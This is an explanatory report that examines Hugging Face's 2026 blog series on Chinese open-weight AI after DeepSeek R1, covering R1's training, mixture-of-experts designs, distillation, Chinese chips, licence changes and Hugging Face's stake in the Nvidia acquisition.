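# Hugging Face's posts on China's open-source AI ecosystem after DeepSeek

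## The three posts, their authors and the DeepSeek release

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download R1 and run it. Its scores in mathematics and programming came close to those of the best American models, whose makers sold access and kept the models on their own servers. A year later Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for sharing AI models, published three posts by Adina Yakefu and Irene Solaiman on what Chinese developers had done since. Yakefu and Solaiman argue that R1 turned open release from a side activity into the normal practice of Chinese AI companies. They say scarce computing power, tight budgets and regulation pushed the companies in the same direction without any agreement among them.

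The first post, *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), appeared on 20 January, the anniversary of the DeepSeek release, and explains why companies that had kept their models closed began to publish them. The second, *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), followed on 27 January and covers model design, licences and the effort to run and train models on Chinese chips. The third, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), came out on 3 February. It discusses the companies one by one, from Alibaba and Tencent to startups such as Moonshot AI, and then their prospects under AI+, the Chinese government's August 2025 plan to spread AI through industry, public services and research. Yakefu and Solaiman date AI+ to 2017 in the first post, but in the third they correctly date it to August 2025 and give 2017 as the date of an older document, the New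 Generation AI Development Plan.

The posts appeared in 2026 but mostly review 2025. Only a few items, such as an image model that the startup Zhipu trained entirely on Chinese chips, are from 2026. Yakefu and Solaiman use "DeepSeek moment" in two ways. It first meant the release of R1 and the shock that followed. By the third post it can mean any Chinese open release with a similar effect, and they apply it to Kimi K2, a model Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

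### The authors and their data

Yakefu follows Chinese releases on the Hub, Hugging Face's public site, almost as they happen. Her posts there in early 2026 are enthusiastic and typically give a new model's size, its licence and a line or two on what it does. Her interest in the subject predates R1, as she posted on Hugging Face about a visual reasoning model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, in December 2024. She also wrote a Hugging Face article introducing the company's blog for Chinese speakers. As of May 2026 her Hub profile, *Adina Yakefu*, listed Hugging Face, a group for Chinese language models and Qwen among her organisations, but gave no job title.

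According to the encyclopedia entry *Irene Solaiman* (as of March 2026), Solaiman was a researcher at OpenAI before she joined Hugging Face as Head of Global Policy in 2022, and she became its Chief Policy Officer in 2025. SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023), a conference biography, lists "responsible releases" among her research subjects. She had worked on that subject since 2019, when she led OpenAI's report on its decision to release the language model GPT-2 in stages. Her 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual release, use through a hosted page, use through a programming interface, download, and fully open. Developers choose among these levels, each of which has its own risks and possibilities for outside scrutiny.

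The scale helps clarify the distinction between open-weight and open-source models, which the series mostly leaves out. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights so that anyone can download and run it. It is open-source in the strict sense only if the developer also publishes the training data and the code under an open licence, so that others could study how it was made and rebuild it. Most of the models in the series are open-weight, but Yakefu and Solaiman call them open source, as much of the industry does.

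For several of their charts they rely on the Hub's *Chinese Open Source Heatmap*, a page that counts the models, datasets and apps that each of a selected group of Chinese organisations has published in the past year. In May 2026 it covered 24 organisations with 1,770 items in total. Qwen had 381, and DeepSeek, in nineteenth place, had 16. The count measures activity and is a poor guide to importance, because a family of models adds an entry for each size and format, while a single influential model adds only one. Not all 24 organisations are companies, since Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, came second with 227 items for its Intern models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had 74. The period covered moves forward daily, so the page now shows a different year from the one in the posts. The choice of organisations matters most for the second post, where Yakefu and Solaiman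 use those on the heatmap for their chart of licences. That chart describes prominent and active publishers, and smaller Chinese developers may behave differently.

Solaiman returned to the subject on 17 March 2026 in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*, written with Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite, but without Yakefu. The report covers the whole Hub, including South Korea, robotics and science. On China, it links back to the series and repeats several figures from it. It extends the series usefully but only weakly confirms it, because the publisher, the data and some of the charts are the same. In the first post, Yakefu and Solaiman state that all their data come from Hugging Face.

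### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

The technical paper released with R1 is the best check on what the series credits to the release. DeepSeek published the weights of two large models, R1 and a related experimental model, R1-Zero. Each has 671 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters, here about 37 billion, to process a given piece of text. Both are based on DeepSeek-V3, a general model the company released in December 2024.

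R1-Zero was a test of whether a model could learn to reason by trial and error alone. DeepSeek's researchers gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and no worked solutions at this stage. The model wrote a batch of attempts at each problem, and a simple program scored each attempt on whether the result was correct and whether the reasoning was kept separate from the answer. Training then compared each score with the batch average, divided the difference by the spread of the scores, and made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer as training went on, but they were hard to read and mixed languages.

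The researchers added steps to fix this in R1 itself. They first trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples and then ran the trial-and-error stage. They collected about 600,000 good reasoning samples from the resulting model and added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing. They then started again from the base model, trained it on the whole set, and finished with another round of trial and error. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition paper, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then the leading commercial reasoning model.

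The release also contained six smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by distillation, or training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's 800,000 samples. The paper reports that a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the competition exam, while a model of the same size trained through large-scale trial and error scored only 47.0%. For a team with few chips, distilling a strong model took less computing power and gave better results. In the second post, Yakefu and Solaiman describe distillation as common in China by the end of 2025, with a few models of 100 to 700 billion parameters used to train many small ones.

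The six are also derivative models, which developers make by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), merging, compressing or otherwise adapting an existing model. American companies make them from Chinese models too. The first post gives the example of Cogito v2.1, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3 that the company Deep Cogito presented in November 2025 as the leading American open-weight model.

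DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also explicitly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to train models for competing products. The two distilled models built on Llama were a partial exception, because Meta's Llama licence still applied to them.

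DeepSeek did not publish the training code, the 800,000 samples, the problems for the trial-and-error stage or the text used to train V3. Hugging Face's engineers pointed this out on 28 January 2025, eight days after the release, when they announced Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing parts. They noted that nobody outside DeepSeek knew how the company had chosen its reasoning data or which training settings worked. They planned first to reproduce the distilled models by collecting reasoning samples from R1, then to reproduce the trial-and-error training behind R1-Zero, and finally to take a base model through the whole sequence. By May 2025 they had finished the first step, with 350,000 checked samples and a 7-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size.

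Yakefu and Solaiman write that DeepSeek openly shared R1's reasoning paths and training methods, which is partly true. Users could read the model's reasoning in full, and the paper explained the method well enough for others to attempt it. But the paper left out some of what they would need to reproduce the training, and R1 belongs at the download level of Solaiman's scale, one level below fully open. The missing parts mattered little to companies that wanted to run or adapt R1, but a good deal to researchers who wanted to know why it worked or what data it had learned from.

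Financial markets took a week to react. On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost about 17% of its value, or close to $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss of any company in American history. Much of the alarm came from the earlier V3 paper, in which DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million on H800 chips, a reduced version that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Investors reasoned that if a model of this quality cost so little to train, the industry might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. The figure covered less than many headlines implied, since it was for V3 rather than R1 and left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek did not give a figure for the extra training that produced R1 until September 2025, when it reported a cost of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*.

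### The publisher's interest

Hugging Face runs a public library of models and earns money from companies that pay for subscriptions and hosting. Those companies come for the models, so the site becomes more valuable as more developers publish openly. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had signed a letter with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and more than twenty other companies, urging the US government to support open models and not restrict them.

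A week after that article Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, a deal it announced on 3 September 2026. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports that about $11.9 billion of this goes to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to staff who stay on. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times revenue, mostly for the site's central position in open AI. According to Nusca's *It's official* (2026), Nvidia is buying the company because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other large customers are developing their own chips, and it expects open-weight models to bring in other buyers. Huang has promised that the Hub will keep accepting open models from every developer and will not require users to have Nvidia's chips.

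The deal had not closed by late October, and Nvidia expected it to close in the first half of 2027. On 28 October, Stan (2026) relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI models and a way to hurt its rivals. A day later, 方 (2026) added in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, a report from Taiwan, that the department had not announced a challenge or a "second request", the formal demand for documents that opens a deeper review.

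Nvidia's filing about the deal with the American securities regulator is more directly relevant to the series. In it, Fox Business reported, Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions on AI models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* paraphrases the filing more fully, saying that many of the important open models come from China, that some groups are lobbying for tighter controls on open models, and that new limits on distributing or using foreign models could hurt both companies. Hugging Face therefore has money at stake in how American officials see Chinese open models. An account in which those models grew "organically" suits it better than one in which they serve a state plan. Yakefu and Solaiman use some form of the word "organically" in the first and third posts.

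That is a reason to test their account against data from elsewhere, but hardly to dismiss it. The sale probably did not shape the posts, because Delangue approached Huang about a deal only in the summer of 2026 (Euronews, 2026). In 2025, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to protect its independence. Nvidia had been a shareholder since a funding round in 2023, yet much of the second post is about Chinese developers learning to do without Nvidia's chips. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the publisher of any later post on that subject.

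## The authors' case that R1 and scarce computing power made openness normal

In Hugging Face's first post, Yakefu and Solaiman write that the Chinese AI industry mostly kept its models closed before R1. Open models had existed for years, but they mainly served researchers and a few special uses, such as work with private data. Chips were scarce, and companies disagreed about whether to publish their models. In their account, R1 changed companies' minds by lowering three barriers, one technical, one to adoption and one psychological.

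### From three barriers to similar designs

The technical barrier was the cost of a model that could reason. Before R1, developers who wanted one had to rent access from a company such as OpenAI or pay for a very large training run. R1 gave them a model they could download or distil instead. Yakefu and Solaiman compare reasoning after R1 to a reusable module that engineers could fit into one system after another. The potential saving was large, because anyone who started from R1 could skip training a base model. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours to train R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

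The adoption barrier was legal and practical, and R1's MIT licence removed much of it. Companies that had relied on closed models put R1 into production, and developers began to talk less about benchmark scores and more about the cost of running it. Many had long seen China's AI industry as a follower, and the psychological barrier was doubt about whether its companies could do such work. Yakefu and Solaiman offer no survey or interviews to support this point, so it is hard to check.

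They then explain why so many companies made similar choices. In the first post, they write that Chinese developers were "not coordinating by agreement, but by constraint". Working under the same limits, the developers arrived at similar designs while still competing.

The shortage of computing power was real. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares AI investment in the two countries in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

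It is easier to see why a shortage of computing power leads to efficient designs than why it leads to open release. Yakefu and Solaiman address this only briefly, when they write that R1 showed how open source and fast iteration could bring rapid progress on limited resources. They could have added that a company with few chips cannot serve customers around the world from its own servers, but it can publish the weights and let customers run the model on theirs. It can also build on its rivals' published models instead of repeating their training, an advantage that Luong describes too. But a company could use others' models without publishing its own, so open release makes sense only if the attention and outside improvements it brings are worth more than the sales it gives up.

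The last step in the argument is that once strong models were free to download, a slightly better score mattered less, and companies began to compete on whole systems. In one of the second post's examples, Moonshot AI published Mooncake, the software that serves its models. Mooncake separates reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, from writing the reply token by token, which depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Operators can then give each stage the machines that suit it. In another example, Baidu's FastDeploy 2.0 relies on heavy quantisation, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Yakefu and Solaiman do not have data on whether customers chose suppliers because of such tools.

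### What mixture of experts saves

The main shared design is mixture of experts (MoE), which leading Chinese developers had adopted "almost unanimously" by the end of 2025, according to the second post. An ordinary (dense) model uses every parameter to process every token. An MoE model instead has layers with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

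DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 256 of these experts in each of 58 layers, plus one shared expert per layer that processes every token. In each of these layers, the router scores how well each of the 256 experts matches the token. Only the eight of these with the highest scores process it, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. To keep a few experts from taking most of the tokens during training, DeepSeek's software slightly lowered the ranking of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones after each step.

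Kimi K2 uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token, or 3.1%, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The largest model in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, or 9.4%. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition, so Kimi K2 needs about 65 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need about 2.1 trillion, or 32 times as many. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the model, so the ratio is the same for training.

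This ratio overstates the benefit, because a dense model with a trillion parameters would probably be better than Kimi K2. Comparing models of equal quality is fairer. Alibaba found that its Qwen3 MoE models, with a fifth of the active parameters, performed about as well as its dense models trained on the same data. In small experiments, Moonshot kept eight experts active and changed the total. To reach the same prediction error as a model with 384 experts, one with 64 needed 1.69 times as much computation, but one with 256 needed only 1.15 times as much. Moonshot settled on 384 because more experts also make the hardware harder to manage. Its later model with 2.8 trillion parameters, *Kimi K3*, has 896 experts, of which 16 are active, according to its model card.

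MoE does not save memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights take up about 1.04 terabytes and need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, although any one token uses only about 33 gigabytes of the weights. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Qwen3-Coder-Next uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token, but a compressed version still took 51 gigabytes of memory on a local computer.

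Spreading experts over many chips also requires sending tokens between the chips. This was difficult on the H800 because Nvidia had slowed its chip-to-chip connections. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and timed the transfers to overlap with computation. MoE therefore eased the shortage of computing power but increased the need for memory and fast connections, which Chinese companies had to address through engineering.

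The second post makes a technical error. Yakefu and Solaiman write that MoE distributes computing power by "dynamically activating different numbers of experts according to task complexity and value", but the routers in DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 pick eight experts for every token, however hard the task. Only the choice of experts changes. Hard problems do use more computation, but mainly because the model generates more tokens before it answers, which Qwen3 lets users limit with a "thinking budget".

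Meituan, a food-delivery company, describes one exception in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Some of this model's experts return a token unchanged, which requires no computation. The router always selects the same number of experts, but the more of these idle ones it includes, the less computation the token receives. LongCat-Flash uses between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters, depending on the token, and Meituan's training method kept the average near 27 billion. A survey of the field, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), contrasts this approach with the usual fixed number. The error does little harm to the economic argument, since the saving comes from using a small share of the parameters each time. But most of these models cannot reduce computation on easy requests in the way the post describes.

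### Large teachers and small models

Few users have enough memory to run the largest MoE models. Yakefu and Solaiman write that models with 0.5 billion to 30 billion parameters are easier to run locally, fine-tune and build into business software. Developers therefore distil their largest models into small ones, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Alibaba built Qwen3 this way. The family has two MoE models and six dense ones, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller models learned from the larger ones by two methods. In off-policy distillation, the small model trains on answers the teacher has already written. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers, and training moves its predictions for each token closer to the teacher's. Alibaba reports in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that distillation worked better and more efficiently than training the small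 models by trial and error, which agrees with DeepSeek's finding for R1. Distillation spreads the cost of the expensive training over the whole family.

As evidence of demand, the second post notes that the Qwen model with the most derivatives has only half a billion parameters and belongs to the Qwen1.5 generation. Qwen1.5 came out in early 2024, before R1, so R1 cannot fully explain the model's popularity. The model has also had longer than its successors to collect derivatives.

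### Chinese chips

Yakefu and Solaiman argue that the shortage also pushed developers towards Chinese chips, first for running models and then for training them. Running a model is easier because its weights are finished and the software only has to produce the right outputs at a useful speed. Training links thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in one can spoil the run. The second post's best example of running a model on Chinese chips is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025. It worked on Huawei and Cambricon chips on the day it was released, and developers received the software to test this themselves.

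The evidence on training is weaker. Yakefu and Solaiman write that Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, trained its Ling models on Chinese chips with performance near that of Nvidia's H800 and cut costs by about 20%. The 20% figure comes from Ant's own paper, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), where Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on its high-performance chip and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system. Ant trained the larger Ling model, which has 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, using five kinds of hardware.

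The paper's hardware table identifies the five chips only as A to E. The expensive one, D, has the same speed and memory as Nvidia's H100 and H800. For the same peak speed, chip A costs about a third less than D at Ant's hourly prices, while B, C and E cost more. Most of the saving therefore probably came from chip A, whose maker the table does not give. The link to Chinese hardware comes from news reports. Chen (2025), in *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips*, cites unnamed people who said that Ant had used chips from Alibaba and Huawei and got results similar to those from the H800. One of them added that Ant still used Nvidia chips and also relied on AMD, another American company. China Daily reported that Ant itself said it had trained its models on both Chinese and Nvidia chips. The 20% saving is thus Ant's estimate for cheaper hardware in general, and only anonymous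 sources support the comparison with the H800. Ant's engineers also found that tiny numerical differences between types of chip could add up over a long training run and change the outcome.

Baidu's claim is better supported. Its paper, *Qianfan-VL* (2025), confirms that the company trained three models for images and text on its own Kunlun P800 chips, using more than 5,000 of them on a single task. Baidu reports a scaling efficiency above 90%, which means that adding chips brought more than nine-tenths of the ideal increase in speed. But the two larger models started from the finished weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from those of Qwen2.5, and Baidu then trained them on about 3 trillion more tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this further training of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, took more than a third as much computation as DeepSeek needed for V3. That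 was a serious test of the chips, although much of the model's ability came from Meta's earlier training run on Nvidia hardware.

The remaining examples date from the start of 2026. Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips, and China Telecom announced the same for its language model TeleChat3. If the announcements are accurate, they go further than Ling or Qianfan-VL, because the training used no foreign chips. But in January 2026 Yakefu and Solaiman could not point to Chinese training hardware for the models at the centre of their argument. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and they name no Chinese training chips for Kimi K2 or Qwen3. Chinese chips had by then become a practical way to run leading models, and companies had begun to train with them, but they had not yet replaced Nvidia's for training the best-known Chinese open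 models. Computing power also remained short, and the second post mentions reports that Zhipu was restricting use of its service for lack of it.

### Whether openness began with R1

The claim that Chinese AI was largely closed before R1 conflicts with a count of models. Luong used a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and found that Chinese open models had outnumbered closed ones since 2023. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. In the United States, closed models always outnumbered open ones. The counts are cumulative and include a handful of models that do not work with text, but neither point would account for a lead that began more than a year before R1.

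The best reply is that a count of models does not show what companies chose for their main products. A small research model counts as much as the model behind a company's chatbot, and a few frequent publishers can outweigh many companies that release nothing. Yakefu and Solaiman concede that open models existed before R1, and say only that they were not the default for most companies. Before R1, for example, Alibaba published dense Qwen2.5 models but kept Qwen2.5-Plus, a larger MoE model, for its paid service. The reply supports the narrower claim that R1 changed how companies treated their best models, but not the broader claim that R1 opened a closed industry. DeepSeek itself had published the weights of V2 and V3 in 2024.

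Alibaba did not change completely after R1 either. Raschka notes that it never released Qwen3-Max as an open-weight model, although it released a stronger one, Qwen3.5, in February 2026. Qwen3-Max had the largest training run of any Chinese model from 2025 in Luong's comparison, so it would be an odd exception if a shortage of computing power led directly to openness. The shortage alone also does not easily explain the timing, because the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before R1. The argument therefore depends on R1 as the trigger, and it is strongest for companies that changed course soon afterwards.

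MoE was in use before R1, and companies outside China use it too. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces its use in modern language models to GShard, a Google translation system from 2020. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) recounts that the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an MoE model, in late 2023. Meta used the design for Llama 4, the American startup Arcee AI for Trinity Large, and the South Korean company SKT for the model in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

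| Model | Developer | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, France | 2023 | 46.7 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, China | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 2025 | 402 | 17 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 flagship | Alibaba, China | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
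| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | 2025 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | 2026 | 400 | 13 | 3.3% |
| A.X K2 | SKT, South Korea | 2026 | 688 | 33 | 4.8% |

Meta had far more chips than any Chinese developer and still chose MoE, which suggests that the design appeals to anyone who wants more from a given amount of computation. Luong credits R1 with making large MoE models popular among open developers, which is easier to defend than the claim that Chinese constraints produced the trend.

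Copying also explains part of the similarity. Moonshot's researchers state in *Kimi K2* that their design resembles DeepSeek-V3. They kept the 61 layers and the eight active experts but raised the total number of experts from 256 to 384. They also halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, to reduce the computation that long texts require. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's methods for attention, and Raschka notes that Mistral, which faced no American chip restrictions of this kind, adopted the V3 design for Mistral 3 Large. Because DeepSeek had published a design that worked, companies could converge on it without an agreement or even the same constraints.

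Yakefu and Solaiman also weaken their own claim that constraint, rather than agreement, aligned Chinese companies. Just after denying that the companies formed alliances, they say in the first post that technology leaders from Zhipu, Moonshot, Qwen and Tencent were "coordinating on shared questions" in a way rarely seen elsewhere. They do not say what the questions were. Such talks make it harder to treat constraint as the only thing that aligned these companies, though they would not amount to a joint plan to publish models.

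## Licences and release practice before R1, in 2025 and in 2026

In Hugging Face's second post, Yakefu and Solaiman write that after R1 Apache 2.0, a permissive licence much like MIT but with an explicit grant of patent rights, became close to the default for Chinese open models. In the third post they write that open source had gone from an option to a "default assumption" in system design, and they expect it to remain the dominant approach among Chinese AI organisations for the near future. Both claims fit what the companies published in 2025 fairly well, but by August 2026 the licence claim no longer fitted several of the largest Chinese models.

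### What the companies released

By Hugging Face's count, Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- to ninefold. Baidu's reversal was the sharpest, because its chief executive had openly argued against open source. In 2025 the company made its models free to use and published the Ernie 4.5 series. Yakefu and Solaiman think open models help Baidu attract developers to PaddlePaddle, its open-source software for building models, and to its Kunlun chips.

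Tencent was among the first large companies to put DeepSeek's models into consumer products, and it tested them widely in-house before publishing many of its own. From May 2025 it sped up its releases in images, video and 3D, where it was already strong, and it has since moved further into language models. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a newsletter issue on new open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) call Tencent a serious player and its Hy4-preview competent, though prone to overthinking.

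ByteDance released some of its work openly, including a model that interprets what is on a screen, a programming model and a dataset for testing reasoning, but kept the main models behind its chatbot, Doubao, closed. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so ByteDance hardly needed open releases to reach users.

Alibaba published Qwen as a broad family of models in many sizes, which other developers could build into their own systems, but it held back its largest models. In early 2026 it seemed to be restricting access further. AI Central, a newsletter, reported that Alibaba's newest models were all closed and linked this to the company's target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba planned to distribute one of these models, Qwen3.6-Plus, through Wukong, a service for business customers that it launched in March.

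The startups had the most to gain from publishing their best work. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax released strong open-weight models within months of R1. At the end of 2025 Z.ai and MiniMax published their most advanced models yet, and soon afterwards they announced plans to go public. Companies known for their apps, such as Meituan, Xiaomi, Bilibili and Xiaohongshu, also began to train and release models. The word "default" therefore fits the startups well, but it fits Alibaba and ByteDance less well because both published a great deal in 2025 while still selling access to important closed models.

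Upload counts are a rough measure of these changes. They can overstate growth because each format counts separately. Baidu, for example, uploaded Ernie 4.5 models in versions for both PaddlePaddle and the more common PyTorch. Large multiples are also easier to reach from a low base. The counts exclude models that a company withholds, so ByteDance's total could grow eightfold while Doubao's main models stayed closed.

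The count can also understate openness, because it leaves out models shared on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and code published elsewhere. Baidu's count for 2024 is zero because it put nothing on the Hub that year, although PaddlePaddle had been open source for years. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, notes that openness in AI can mean many things. A model that anyone may resell counts the same as one that large companies may resell only with permission.

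### From custom terms to MIT and Apache 2.0

Before R1, some of the best-known Chinese models came with custom licences. DeepSeek wrote its own for V3, which allowed commercial use but listed forbidden purposes, and Alibaba did the same for the 72-billion-parameter model in its Qwen2.5 family. Brand and Lambert recall a period when such licences, including Meta's for Llama, were popular. They say DeepSeek's switch to the MIT licence for R1 led many developers, mostly Chinese, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025. Their account supports the second post on licensing, where R1's influence is easiest to see.

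The switch was smaller for Alibaba than for DeepSeek. Most sizes of Qwen2.5 already had Apache 2.0 licences in 2024, and with Qwen3 Alibaba extended them to the 235-billion-parameter flagship. According to Yakefu and Solaiman, one reason for the general trend is that companies' lawyers already know the standard licences, whereas custom terms may raise new legal obstacles.

The programmer Simon Willison reviewed the Chinese models released in July 2025 and found that Qwen's were all under Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's under MIT. The only exception was Kimi K2, according to *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (Willison, 2026), his running collection of posts on models whose terms fall short of the standard definition of open source. Moonshot had added a condition to the model's MIT licence that required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly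 revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

ScanCode LicenseDB, a database that companies can use to check software licences, classifies K2's licence (*Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*) as "Permissive", but Willison does not accept it as open source. In practice, the condition affected very few companies and required them only to display a line of text on the screen.

Another reason the second post emphasises Apache 2.0 is that it uses the heatmap, where Qwen has by far the most entries. The MIT licence was at least as common among the best-known large models of 2025, since DeepSeek and Z.ai both used it. This barely weakens the argument, because both licences are permissive.

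### Tighter terms in 2026

Kimi K3 was the clearest break. Moonshot offered it on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The licence posted with *Kimi K3* still begins like MIT's but adds a rule for "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. A company that runs such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

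The rule does not cover finished products that only use a model for particular features, or services that only relay requests to someone else's servers. Internal use is free at any size. The display rule from K2 remains, with the new name. Willison notes that Moonshot no longer describes the licence as modified MIT and calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. According to the blog, Moonshot changed the licence because training a model of this size is expensive, and the earlier licences let other companies host Kimi and keep all the revenue. But Moonshot is short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups after the K3 launch, so it still needs those companies to serve customers. The new licence lets it keep their help and ask for a share of the revenue.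 Yakefu and Solaiman treat scarce computing power as a reason for openness, but here it also partly explains a restriction.

Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8-Max. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that hosting businesses need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million over any 12 consecutive months. The same rule applies to any "AI Work Assistant" above that revenue, so Alibaba's terms, unlike Moonshot's rule for hosts, cover some makers of finished products. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article, describes the products in this category as coding assistants and adds that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model.

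These terms are stricter than Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence, but Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8 is the first generation to bring a "Qwen-Max-class model to open release". The downloadable model has 2.4 trillion parameters and handles only text. Alibaba's hosted version also accepts images, includes built-in tools and can answer without a reasoning stage.

Alibaba also kept a smaller model under the old terms. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the 27-billion-parameter version can run on consumer hardware and, once compressed, on a laptop. Forkast expects outside developers to use mostly this version and so notice little change.

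Z.ai used the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2, then switched to a custom licence for GLM-5.3. Brand and Lambert quote the new clause, which applies to hosting and fine-tuning businesses that, including their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides, within reason, what the review involves. The clause affects only very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and it does not mention payment.

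Brand and Lambert report that MiniMax also requires an agreement for use of its M3 model above a revenue threshold, and prohibits some uses. This was partly a return to its earlier practice. An earlier MiniMax licence required anyone who distributed its models, or products that used them, to display "Built with MiniMax AI". Developers who used its models to train or improve another model and released the result had to start that model's name with "MiniMax".

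DeepSeek is missing from Brand and Lambert's account of labs that tightened their terms. It was still using MIT for V3.2 in December 2025.

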